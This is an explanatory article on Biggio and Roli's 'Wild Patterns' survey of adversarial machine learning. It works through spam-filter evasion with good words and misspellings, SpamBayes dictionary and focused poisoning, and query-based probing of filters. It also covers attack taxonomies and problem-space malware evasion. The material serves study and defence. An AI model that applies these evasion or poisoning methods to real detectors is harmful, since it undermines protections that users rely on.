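# The adversary model in Biggio and Roli's "Wild Patterns" tutorials and survey on adversarial machine learning

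## The tutorials, the survey and the basic concepts behind them

"Wild Patterns" is the name of a survey article and a half-day tutorial on adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on systems that learn from data and how to defend against them. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari wrote the article and taught the tutorial. They treat an attack on a learning system as a security problem. The system's designer first writes an adversary model, which security engineers also call a threat model, describing what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The designer then works out the most damaging attack and measures how far the system's performance falls.

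Much of the research at machine-learning conferences has started from a narrower description of the attacker than the Cagliari model gives. It fixes how far the attacker may change an input and looks for the worst-case input within that distance. The Cagliari model is worth examining to see whether its fuller description is more useful and whether it resembles the people who attack real systems.

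### The survey, the tutorials and their authors

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reviews about a decade of work on attacks against spam filters, malware detectors and image-recognition systems. The survey appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December 2017 and in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in December 2018. A wild pattern is an input deliberately altered to mislead a learning system. Researchers in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) call this an adversarial example. Biggio and Roli argue that deep-learning researchers rediscovered, from 2014 on, phenomena that security researchers already knew. They have an interest in this claim because a good part of the earlier work is their own.

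The tutorials predate the survey. Roli gave one at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition in 2016, and its abstract, IAPR's *Adversarial Pattern Recognition*, published by the International Association for Pattern Recognition, already defines the main attacks. A 2017 edition at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, was titled "Adversarial Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning", and Biggio, in *Talks*, describes the survey as the review article that goes with it. He lists four more editions in 2018, at IJCAI-ECAI (artificial intelligence), EUSIPCO (signal processing), ECCV (computer vision) and ACM CCS (computer security). The conference programmes confirm the last two. ECCV (2018) scheduled a half-day tutorial by Biggio and Roli for the morning of 8 September, under the title "Adversarial ML", and ACM SIGSAC's *Agenda* for ACM CCS lists "Wild Patterns" on the morning of 15 October.

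The abstract of the 2018 tutorial, Roli's *Wild patterns* (2018), gives four aims: to introduce the fundamentals to the security community, to explain how to design a classifier for a task with an opponent, to present techniques for measuring and improving performance under attack, and to show applications. The 2016 abstract gives nearly the same four aims, but addresses the pattern-recognition community. The 2018 abstract adds deep learning and object recognition. The method was already in place, and deep networks became one more kind of classifier to apply it to.

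Biggio received his doctorate at Cagliari in 2010 and has been a full professor there since 2024, according to his own page, *Battista Biggio*. Roli founded and directs the Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRA Lab), which dates from 1996 according to sAIfer Lab's *Pattern Recognition and Applications Lab*. The laboratory first specialised in combining several classifiers into one. Roli now also works at the University of Genoa, and in 2024 the PRA Lab in Cagliari joined with a laboratory in Genoa to form the sAIfer Lab. In 2015 Biggio, Roli and other members of the PRA Lab set up a company, Pluribus One. It sells security products based on machine learning, including protection for web services and users' devices, according to *AI Security and Safety* by Demontis, Pintor and colleagues. Biggio and Roli both listed the company as an affiliation on the survey.

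The survey won the Best Paper Award and medal of *Pattern Recognition*. Biggio dates the award to 2021, while the laboratory's timeline gives 2020. Fraunhofer HHI (2021), whose researchers won the same prize for another paper, called it the 2020 award and reported that it was announced in January 2021, which probably explains the difference.

### Features, weights and thresholds

Biggio presented the tutorial's material at a winter school on quantitative systems biology in Trieste in November 2018. In his slides, also called *Wild Patterns*, he explains the basic concepts to people outside computer security, mostly using spam as an example.

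A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A first step converts the input into a list of numbers, called the feature vector and written x = (x₁, x₂, …), and the classifier works on this vector. In a simple text filter, each number is 1 if a certain word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. For a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, the features can be the grey levels of the pixels, giving a vector with 784 entries.

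The simplest useful classifier is linear. It has one weight for each feature, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and compares the sum with a threshold. Biggio's example is SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that works in this way. Suppose that the word "buy" has weight 1 and "viagra" has weight 5, and that the threshold is 5. An email that reads "Buy Viagra!" scores 6, and the filter marks it as spam. In symbols, with w for the list of weights and t for the threshold, the rule is

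f(x) = sign(w·x − t),

where w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, and a positive sign means spam.

A learning algorithm sets the classifier's weights using training data, a collection of inputs labelled with their correct classes. It searches for weights that reproduce those labels, guided by the loss, a number that grows as the classifier makes more or worse errors on the data. Biggio and Roli write the loss as L(D, w), for training data D and weights w. Learning algorithms usually minimize the loss plus a regularization term, which penalizes overly complicated solutions. A classifier that fits its training examples perfectly may have done little more than memorize them, and the penalty is meant to make it perform well on new inputs. To check this, the designer keeps some labelled examples, the test data, out of training and counts the classifier's errors on them.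 Biggio and Roli also use "test time" for the whole period after training, when the classifier is in use.

A linear classifier can only separate the classes with a straight line, or with the equivalent of one in many dimensions. Nonlinear classifiers draw curved boundaries. One kind that recurs throughout the Cagliari work is the support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples:

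g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, with k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its class, written as +1 for malicious or −1 for legitimate, and αᵢ is the importance training assigned to it. The function k is 1 when x coincides with the example and falls towards 0 as the two move apart, at a rate set by γ. The constant b shifts the threshold. An input close to many important malicious examples gets a high score. A neural network is also nonlinear. It passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

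Anyone who sees the weights of a linear filter can tell which words matter. Biggio points out that nonlinear filters have no such clear relationship between features and parameters. The gradient of the score partly makes up for this by listing, for each feature, how fast the score changes when only that feature changes a little. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w for every email. For the support vector machine above, it is a sum of terms that each point towards or away from one training example, and it differs from one input to the next. One therefore has to recompute it after each step, but the formula is short and takes little computation.

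Learning algorithms also commonly use gradients, but of the loss with respect to the weights. They keep the data fixed and adjust the weights in the direction that reduces errors. An attacker can use the same mathematics to change the input in the direction that makes the classifier err, while keeping the weights fixed.

### Two assumptions that an attacker breaks

Biggio sets out what he calls the classical statistical model of classification. A source produces raw data, a measurement turns them into feature vectors, and a learning algorithm uses the vectors to produce a classifier. His example is a machine that reads printed characters. The model makes two assumptions that textbooks seldom state: the source of the data is given and does not depend on the classifier, and the noise affecting the data is random.

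Both assumptions are reasonable for many of the field's early applications. Biggio mentions the detection of particle tracks in bubble chambers, a task from the 1960s. The software that later examines the photograph has no effect on the track a particle leaves or on where the film is scratched. One can therefore treat the training data and the later data as independent draws from a single distribution, and the error rate on test data is then an unbiased estimate of the error rate in use.

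Spam filtering breaks the first assumption. Suppose the filter has also learned, from legitimate office mail, a weight of −2 for "conference" and −3 for "meeting". The spammer adds both words to the end of the earlier email that scored 6. Its score drops to 1, below the threshold of 5, and the email goes through with its advertisement intact. The spammer chose these words because of their weights, and would have had reason to add others if the filter had learned negative weights for other words instead. The source of the data therefore now depends on the classifier.

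The second assumption also fails. In another of Biggio's examples, the spammer writes "Buy Vi@gra" and adds "Dublin University". The misspelling damages the text much as a smudge damages a scanned page, except that the spammer has targeted the word that gives the message away. Biggio describes such noise as crafted to maximize the classification error. This is an idealization, since Biggio and Roli say in their survey that spammers pick innocent words by guessing at random from a vocabulary, which falls well short of the maximum. A well-informed and patient spammer could reach it, however, so a designer may want to know it even if current spammers make less effort.

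Biggio calls tasks with an adversary a "mission impossible" for the classical model. This seems too strong if it means that classifiers trained in the ordinary way are useless against spam, since he reports that a filter from his own laboratory worked well for a while. But it does follow from his argument that the error rate on test data stops being a guide to the error rate in use once somebody has a reason to change the inputs. A filter that misses one spam email in a hundred on the test data may miss nearly all of them a month later, and nobody could have predicted this from test data drawn from the old distribution, however much they had.

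The distinction between the two kinds of noise is older than machine learning, and Biggio borrows it from communication theory. Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming both studied how to send a message over a channel that corrupts some of its symbols. In Shannon's model, the channel alters each symbol at random with some probability, and the number of errors is unlikely to be far above average. In Hamming's model, the channel acts like an adversary and can corrupt any symbols, even in the worst possible places, as long as the total number of errors stays under a bound.

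Suppose a sender transmits each bit of a 100-bit message three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote within each group of three. If the channel flips each of the 300 transmitted bits with a probability of 1 in 100, about three flips occur per message. They usually land in different groups, where the vote corrects them, so the whole message arrives intact about 97 times in 100. An adversary who can choose where to place exactly three flips can damage the message every time, because two flips in the same group outvote the correct bit.

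The error rate on test data measures average performance, as in Shannon's treatment of codes, while security evaluation needs a worst-case measure, as in Hamming's. A worst-case measure makes sense only with a bound on what the adversary can change. An adversary who may flip every bit defeats any code, and a spammer who may rewrite the whole email can always get something past the filter. Spam filtering differs from coding in that the designer of a code can choose valid messages far enough apart that a known number of errors never turns one into another, whereas the designer of a filter can't control how close spam lies to ordinary mail. The bound also has to reflect what a spammer can change while the email still reads as an advertisement, which a simple count of errors doesn't capture.

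### The adversary model in outline

Biggio and Roli describe the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability before evaluating the classifier. The goal is what the attacker is after, such as getting one email past the filter or making the filter useless to everybody. Knowledge is which of the training data, features, learning algorithm and learned weights the attacker knows. Capability is what the attacker can change and by how much, and the bound from Hamming's channel applies here. Once these three parts are fixed, finding the best attack becomes an optimization problem. The best attack is the change within the attacker's capability that best serves the goal, as far as the attacker's knowledge allows one to calculate it. In a keynote of October 2025, Biggio (2025) still presented attacks under the heading "Wild Patterns", sorted by the kind of harm the attacker intends.

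The attacker's capability also separates the two attacks that take up most of the tutorials. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, as in the email with "conference" and "meeting" at the end. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong weights. The abstract of the 2016 tutorial describes evasion as already a relevant threat in several applications and poisoning as the subtler of the two. A poisoner usually controls only a small fraction of the training examples and needs a way to insert them, which some systems provide by learning from the data they receive in operation. IAPR gives the example of PDFRate, an online service that looked for malware in PDF files and could update its classifier using feedback from its users, any of whom might be an attacker.

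## From attacks on spam filters to a classification of attacks

The spammer easily got past SpamAssassin by adding "conference" and "meeting" to an email because the weights were visible and the added words didn't make the advertisement less effective. Spammers don't usually see the weights, and many disguises weaken the advertisement.

Changes that get a spam email past a filter can also make it less persuasive, as a second example in Biggio and Roli's lectures illustrates. The email is a share tip that opens "Start 2007 with a bang!", and the filter blocks anything that scores above 0. "Start" has weight 2, while "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have weight 1 each, so the email scores 6. If the spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", the filter doesn't recognize those words and the score drops to 3. Adding "campus", with weight −4, brings it to −1 and the email gets through. The spammer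 could also reach −1 by leaving the text alone and adding "campus" and "university" (−3) at the bottom, which would probably put off fewer buyers than misspelling the headline.

### A game between filter and spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the paper from which Biggio and Roli date the field, made such costs central. It describes a game between a spam filter's designer and a spammer. The designer gains a little from every correct decision, loses a little when spam gets through, and loses much more when the filter blocks a legitimate email. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but incurs a cost for every feature changed, and so never makes changes that cost more than the delivery is worth.

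Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues judged that finding one is generally intractable, and it would require exact probabilities that neither player has. They studied a single round instead. A filter learns from clean mail, the spammer finds the best reply to that filter, and the designer finds the best reply to the spammer.

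Their filter is naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. It gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of a ratio, the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights. This makes it a linear filter like the one in the share-tip example. The spammer's best reply solves

minimize Σᵢ Wᵢδᵢ subject to Σᵢ Δᵢδᵢ ≥ gap(x), with each δᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

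Here δᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes change i, Wᵢ is the penalty for making it, Δᵢ is how far it lowers the score, and gap(x) is how far the original email's score lies above the threshold. In the share tip the gap is 6. If every change has a penalty of 1, the lowest total penalty for getting the email past the filter is 2, for example by adding "campus" and "university".

The designer can do the same calculation. For an incoming email x′, the improved filter considers every spam x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

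P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′,

where A(x) is the spammer's best disguise of x. (Spam that the spammer would have sent unchanged counts too.) An advertisement with just enough innocent words to slip under the threshold is what the spammer's calculation produces, so the improved filter blocks it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the improved filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

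The recovery from 481 to 93 looks almost too good, and it depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the filter's weights and believes that the filter is still the ordinary one. The formula implies that a spammer could escape by adding more good words than necessary, so that the email would stay under the threshold even if any one of them were removed, because no spam in the calculation is changed into such an email.

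They also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled when the spammer could only add words. Good words that spammers overused came to indicate spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then stopped indicating spam and spammers went back to them, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

### Finding good words by sending test messages

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a spammer rarely has perfect knowledge of the filter, and asked how much one could learn by experiment. Their spammer has an account behind the filter, sends it test messages, and sees which ones arrive. The spammer only needs to find one email that gets through and is nearly as good for the spammer as the best one that could, without reconstructing the filter. The number of tests this takes must stay manageable as the number of features grows.

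For linear filters that record only whether each word is present, they proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But they also proved that it is easy to find a disguise that needs few changes. The spammer starts with any email that the filter accepts and lists the words in which it differs from the ideal advertisement. The spammer then undoes these differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the email, and tries to replace pairs of differences with a single new one. When neither step helps any more, the email has at most twice as many changes as necessary.

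Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but is trained to predict the labels directly. The attacker was mostly limited to changing words from a 23,000-word dictionary. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the attack failed at the outset because it found no word that changed the filter's decision. In the remaining runs, it usually came within 17% of the lowest possible cost and never exceeded that minimum by more than half. The attack was slow, though, and needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes.

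A spammer sending millions of emails would rather have a list of words that works for most of them. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for such lists on the same data. Some of their attacks are passive, with no access to the filter. Adding random dictionary words made emails look more like spam, probably because spammers already used them heavily. Common English words helped, but a typical spam needed more than 800 of them. Words common in English but rare in spam worked far better.

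In the active attacks, the spammer again sends test messages. The spammer starts with an accepted email and changes it word by word towards a blocked email, until a single word makes the difference. The spammer then takes the version that the filter only just blocks and adds dictionary words to it, one per test. Any word that gets the email through is a good word. A longer procedure also compares good words with bad ones to find the strongest. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

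| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Yet nine words were enough to defeat it, because its training had produced some very large negative weights. A designer choosing between the two filters on ordinary test data would have picked the one that is easier to defeat by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 test messages are reasonable if they help get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

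Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. The strongest good words cut the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the old word list, and Lowd and Meek assume, "and hope", that designers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

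### Image spam

In all of these attacks, the spammer changes only the values of the filter's features and leaves the list of features as it was. Around 2004 (the lectures give that year, the survey 2005), spammers went further and began to put the advertisement into an attached picture, with meaningless text in the body of the email. Filters did not analyse the content of pictures, so the classifier received none of the words that would have identified the message as spam.

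Developers responded in two ways. Some compared attachments with signatures of known spam images. Roli and his colleagues at Cagliari used optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads printed text in an image, and passed the recovered words to the classifier along with the rest of the email. They released this as Bayes OCR, a plug-in for SpamAssassin.

Spammers then added noise to the images, which defeated both the signatures and the OCR but left the text readable to people. Biggio and Roli point out that the result looked like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to block spammers' programs.

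The Cagliari laboratory's next plug-in, Image Cerberus, looked for signs that somebody had obscured the text in an image, rather than trying to read it. These signs included broken characters, characters joined by bits of background, and uneven backgrounds. Senders of ordinary pictures have little reason to make text hard for software to read, so obscured text was evidence of spam.

Image spam has since declined, but Biggio and Roli do not claim that the detectors caused this. They use the episode to argue that designers should simulate attacks before deployment instead of waiting for them. This is difficult, because a designer who had perfectly solved the spammer's problem as Dalvi and colleagues posed it, over the words of an email, would not have predicted image spam. Dalvi and colleagues were aware of this limitation and proposed as future work a game in which new features can appear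 in each round.

### The three axes of the Berkeley taxonomy

By 2006 there was enough work on particular attacks to make a classification useful. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley proposed one in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Their main example is an intrusion detection system, which monitors a network's traffic and labels each event normal or an intrusion. They classify attacks along three axes.

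Influence describes whether the attacker can affect training. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack does not affect training, but probes the trained classifier or analyses it offline to discover what it lets through. Biggio and Roli's poisoning corresponds to causative attacks, and their evasion to exploratory attacks.

Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a continuous spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. A targeted attacker wants one particular intrusion, or a small set of them, to succeed, while an indiscriminate attacker is content with any.

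Security violation refers to the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity attack, the system classifies intrusions as normal. In an availability attack, it makes so many errors that it becomes useless, and an administrator may have to switch it off.

In a longer version, *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues explain what they took from computer security. A security analysis needs security goals, which state what must not happen to the protected assets, and a threat model, which for them covers the attacker's motivation and capabilities. The third axis comes from the goals of integrity, which means keeping attackers away from the system's assets, and availability, which means keeping them from disrupting normal operation. Of the other two axes, influence describes a capability and specificity describes how narrow the attacker's intention is. The Berkeley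 group also adopted the security engineer's habit of assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm and of overestimating attackers when in doubt.

The 2010 version ties the security violations more closely to types of error. An integrity attack works through false negatives, malicious inputs that pass as harmless. An availability attack usually works through false positives, harmless inputs that the system blocks, whereas the 2006 paper had counted both types of error. Combining influence with violation gives four kinds of attack, which the 2010 paper illustrates with spam:

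| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Mis-train the filter so that a later spam gets through | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks legitimate email |
| Exploratory | Disguise spam so that the existing filter accepts it | Flood somebody's inbox |

Each kind of attack has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, which makes eight classes. The causative integrity attack is the least obvious. Suppose a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that ignores word order cannot distinguish them. If the filter retrains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it is more likely to accept the advertisement later.

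Such a table shows which types of attack nobody has studied. The attacks of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek are all exploratory integrity attacks. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that the spammer has not tampered with the training data. Lowd and Meek's remedy of frequent retraining gives an attacker regular opportunities to tamper with it.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

People who worked on spam filters had already wondered whether such attacks were real. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an earlier experiment in which a poisoned filter became more likely to classify messages as spam, and so blocked more legitimate mail. The experimenters suggested that filters ignore common words, because an attacker can easily guess them.

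In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads that sorts email into spam, legitimate and unsure. They assumed that an organization retrains the filter periodically, for instance weekly, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but cannot choose the headers, and the attack emails are always labelled as spam in the training data. This labelling seems to favour the defender, since it is correct.

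In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a whole English dictionary, or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. SpamBayes learns to associate all of these words with spam, so legitimate emails, which contain many of them, look more like spam to the filter. With 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 (1%), the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Users who lose that much mail will probably switch the filter off and then see all the spam, so an availability attack can also help somebody who only wants to advertise.

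The attack is larger than the 1% figure suggests, because each attack email is very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail combined. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this but say that the number of messages is easier to notice than the number of tokens.

Their focused attack blocks one specific email. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid sends spam containing words likely to appear in it, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails and an inbox of 5,000. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. The paper gives 300 as 16% of the training mail, but it is 6% of an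 inbox of 5,000, so it is unclear what share this stronger result requires.

They also tested a defence that trains small filters with and without each new email and rejects the email if including it makes the filters noticeably worse. It caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It could not distinguish focused attack emails from other mail, because they target a message that has not arrived yet.

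### Knowledge, capability and a derived attack

The Berkeley taxonomy has no axis for what the attacker knows. The 2010 paper instead assumes in general that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data. A designer also cannot tell how much damage an attack could do by placing it in one of the eight classes.

*Security evaluation of pattern classifiers under attack* (2014), by Biggio, Roli and their Cagliari colleague Giorgio Fumera, filled both gaps. In the lectures, Biggio and Roli credit that paper with the levels of knowledge and the explicit limits on capability, such as a maximum distance an input may move, d(x, x′) ≤ d_max. Once these are fixed, the designer can calculate the best attack and the damage it does. In the survey, Biggio and Roli present the framework as an extension of the Berkeley taxonomy.

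Each of these elements had some precedent. Dalvi and colleagues had derived their attack by optimization ten years earlier. Nelson and colleagues had represented the attacker's knowledge as the probability of each word appearing in the victim's next email, and looked for the attack email that would most raise the next email's expected spam score. If the attacker knows nothing, the best attack email includes every possible word, which the dictionary attack approximates. The focused attack covers the case where the attacker knows the next email exactly and needs to include only its words. In 2012 *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumed an attacker who knows the training data, called this generally unrealistic, and kept it as a worst case.

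The earlier derivations, however, were tied to particular filters. The Cagliari framework separates the assumptions about the attacker from the choice of classifier, so a designer can vary one assumption and recalculate the attack. In the share tip example, counting only the words whose weights are given above, a spammer who knows the weights and may make one change can lower the score to 2 at best, by adding "campus", and the filter blocks the email. With two changes, the lowest possible score is −1, and the email gets through. A spammer who may also make two changes but has to estimate the weights from other mail might misspell "start" and add "university" instead. That email would score 1, and the filter would still block it.

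## The attacker's goal and capability

The attacker's capability includes the limit on how many changes the spammer could make, which determined whether the share tip got past the filter. The designer also has to decide what the attacker is trying to achieve, because the best change for getting one email delivered does little to make the filter useless.

### Three parts of the goal

Biggio and Roli divide the goal into security violation, attack specificity and error specificity.

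Biggio and Roli keep the Berkeley taxonomy's two security violations but define them by whether the system still works normally. An integrity violation leaves normal operation undisturbed, while an availability violation denies legitimate users functions they normally have. They also include the privacy violation, absent from the Berkeley group's table, in which the attacker obtains confidential information about the system, its users or its data.

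Attack specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate, as in the Berkeley taxonomy. The target can be a particular user or service as well as a particular sample.

Error specificity is whether the attacker wants the classifier to output one particular wrong class (error-specific) or any wrong class (error-generic). The distinction doesn't arise in spam filtering, where "legitimate" is the only wrong answer for a spam email. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, the 2014 paper that set out the Cagliari framework, accordingly defines the goal by violation and attack specificity alone. The Cagliari group needed the distinction once it attacked classifiers with many classes. Biggio (2022), in *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, explains it with a robot that recognises household objects. An error-generic attacker wants the robot to mistake a bottle of detergent for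 any other object, while an error-specific attacker wants it to mistake the detergent for a cup.

The error-specific attacker has the harder task. Suppose the classifier gives an image of the bottle a score of 5 for "detergent", 4 for "sponge" and 1 for "cup", and outputs the class with the highest score. The error-generic attacker only has to close the gap of 1 between "detergent" and "sponge". An error-specific attacker who wants the output "cup" has to close a gap of 4 and also overtake "sponge". Every error-specific success is also an error-generic success, so a designer who tests only error-specific attacks may think the classifier is safer than it is.

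The 2014 paper also assumes that the attacker is rational and pursues the goal as well as their knowledge and capability allow. The designer can then write the goal as a function and look for the change to the data that maximizes it.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

Deep learning researchers use some of the same words differently. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) list four goals for someone attacking a neural network, all of them integrity violations. The attacker may want to lower the network's confidence or to cause any misclassification. In "targeted misclassification", the attacker produces an input that the network assigns to a chosen class, for example a set of speckles that it reads as a digit. In "source/target misclassification", the attacker starts from a particular input, such as an image of one digit, and adds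 a few speckles so that the network reads it as another. "Targeted" here describes the output class, whereas Biggio and Roli use it to describe the victim. They explain in a footnote that they avoid the other usage because earlier work on security had already used the word in their sense.

The two usages can classify the same attack differently. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) alters every malicious sample in its data so that a classifier will label it benign. The paper calls these attacks targeted because "benign" is the chosen label. In Biggio and Roli's terms, they are error-specific but indiscriminate, since the attacker has no preference among the malicious samples. Conversely, a fugitive might wear patterned glasses so that a face-recognition camera mistakes him for somebody else, no matter whom. Biggio and Roli would call this attack targeted, while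 Papernot and colleagues would call it plain misclassification.

The output-class meaning seems to have become the standard one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, uses "targeted" in this way and doesn't mention the older meaning where it defines the attacker's goals. Even the Cagliari group has partly adopted the newer usage. In his 2022 course, Biggio puts "targeted" in brackets after "error-specific" and "indiscriminate" after "error-generic". A report that a defence stops most targeted attacks is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how its writers use the word. It may mean that the defence protects particular victims, or only that it prevents the harder kind of error.

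### What the attacker can change

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's capability by the attacker's influence and the limits on how the attacker can manipulate data. Influence is either exploratory or causative. They define a causative attacker as one who can change both training and test data, although not every causative attack needs both. In the SpamBayes experiments, the attackers only had to send their dictionary emails and wait for the filter to retrain. Other attackers who poison training data also have to prepare an input that later exploits the damage.

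Papernot and colleagues exclude tampering with training. Their scale of "adversarial capabilities" mostly ranks what the attacker can find out, from the full training data and network architecture down to a collection of inputs and outputs. Biggio and Roli would count most of this as knowledge.

To state the limits on manipulation, Biggio and Roli write D_c for the samples that the attacker starts with, such as a batch of spam emails. The feasible set Φ(D_c) contains every altered version D_c′ that the attacker is able to produce. A function A measures how well an altered version serves the attacker's goal, given the attacker's knowledge θ. The best attack is then

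D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c),

where "arg max" stands for the choices that give A its highest value. The formula covers both evasion and poisoning, since the altered samples may be test inputs or training examples.

In the share-tip example, the feasible set is small enough to count. The email contains five words with known weights ("start", "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year") and lacks two others ("campus" and "university"). A spammer who may change at most two of these seven words can produce 29 versions of the email (the original, seven with one change and 21 with two). Only two versions get past the filter. One adds "campus" and "university" and scores −1, and the other misspells "start", adds "campus" and scores exactly 0. If the spammer may change only one word, there are eight versions and the filter blocks them all.

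*Phantomware* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic malware to train detectors, calls the versions of a malicious program that still work and that the detector misclassifies the "feasible evasion set". If this set is empty, as it is for the spammer allowed only one change, no attack algorithm can succeed on that sample. A failed attack doesn't prove that the set is empty, because the search may have missed versions that would have worked.

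In their lectures, Biggio and Roli use several applications to show what limits an attacker in practice. A spam email, for example, has to remain understandable to its readers. Nobody has a formula for this, so the designer instead limits how many words can change, which is one case of the distance limit d(x, x′) ≤ d_max. Much of the research on images uses only a distance limit.

Malicious software has to keep working after the attacker alters it. In the lectures' example of network attacks, the packets must still execute on the victim's computer and usually have to exploit a known vulnerability. The constraint is more exact for PDF malware. In the Cagliari experiments, each feature is the number of times a keyword such as "/Page" or "/Encoding" occurs in the file. An attacker can add objects to a PDF fairly safely, but removing one may corrupt the file or the malicious code inside it. Biggio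 therefore adds the condition x ≤ x′, so no feature may decrease. The same condition suits detectors that inspect a program's code without running it, because an attacker can insert instructions that never run.

If an attacker can only increase features, a designer can use a detector whose score never falls when a feature rises, so the attacker can't lower the score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses this property, called monotonicity, to prove that some detectors are robust by construction. The share-tip filter lacks it because "campus" and "university" have negative weights. Setting these weights to zero would stop a spammer from lowering the score by adding words, but the filter would no longer treat "campus" as evidence that an email is legitimate, and might block more ordinary mail.

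The survey recounts that researchers had shown before 2004 that fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material could fool recognition systems, and the lectures mention that hackers defeated the fingerprint readers of two iPhone models within days of their release. This attacker is limited in a different way, because a fake is an imperfect copy of a live finger. The attacker can't choose the measurements the sensor will record and has to accept whatever the copying process preserves. If the designer assumed a perfect copy, nothing in the measurements would distinguish it from the live finger.

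For attacks on training data, the feasible set mainly limits how many examples the attacker can add. Limiting only the number of emails would still allow the very long emails used against SpamBayes.

Limits can also apply to particular features. For an image, Biggio and Roli give each pixel a lower and an upper bound. If an attacker can put a sticker on an object but can't alter the scenery behind it, the designer sets both bounds for each background pixel to its original value.

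### Feature vectors that match no file

Most of these constraints apply to feature vectors, but a malware writer edits programs. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) examine this gap in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as programs or emails, and a feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). Even if the attacker calculates that x + δ would evade the detector, they still need a working program whose features are x + δ.

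For software, there is usually no way to calculate a program from a desired feature vector. Many programs can share one vector, and some vectors match no program. The mapping from programs to vectors is also usually not differentiable, so the gradient shows which features to change but not how to edit the code.

DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, illustrates the difficulty. It records which of a very large number of items, such as permissions, web addresses and text strings, an app contains. Suppose the gradient indicates that one additional function call would make a malicious app look harmless. The call won't work without valid parameters, and it may need other code that the app doesn't contain. Adding these can change other features, and Pierazzi and colleagues call those changes side-effect features, written η. The app that the attacker builds therefore has the vector x + δ + η, where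 x is the original app's vector and δ is the intended change. Since η doesn't follow the gradient, it may help the attacker or undo the benefit of δ.

They define an attack in the problem space as a search over sequences of edits T:

minimize f_t(φ(T(z))), subject to T(z) satisfying Γ.

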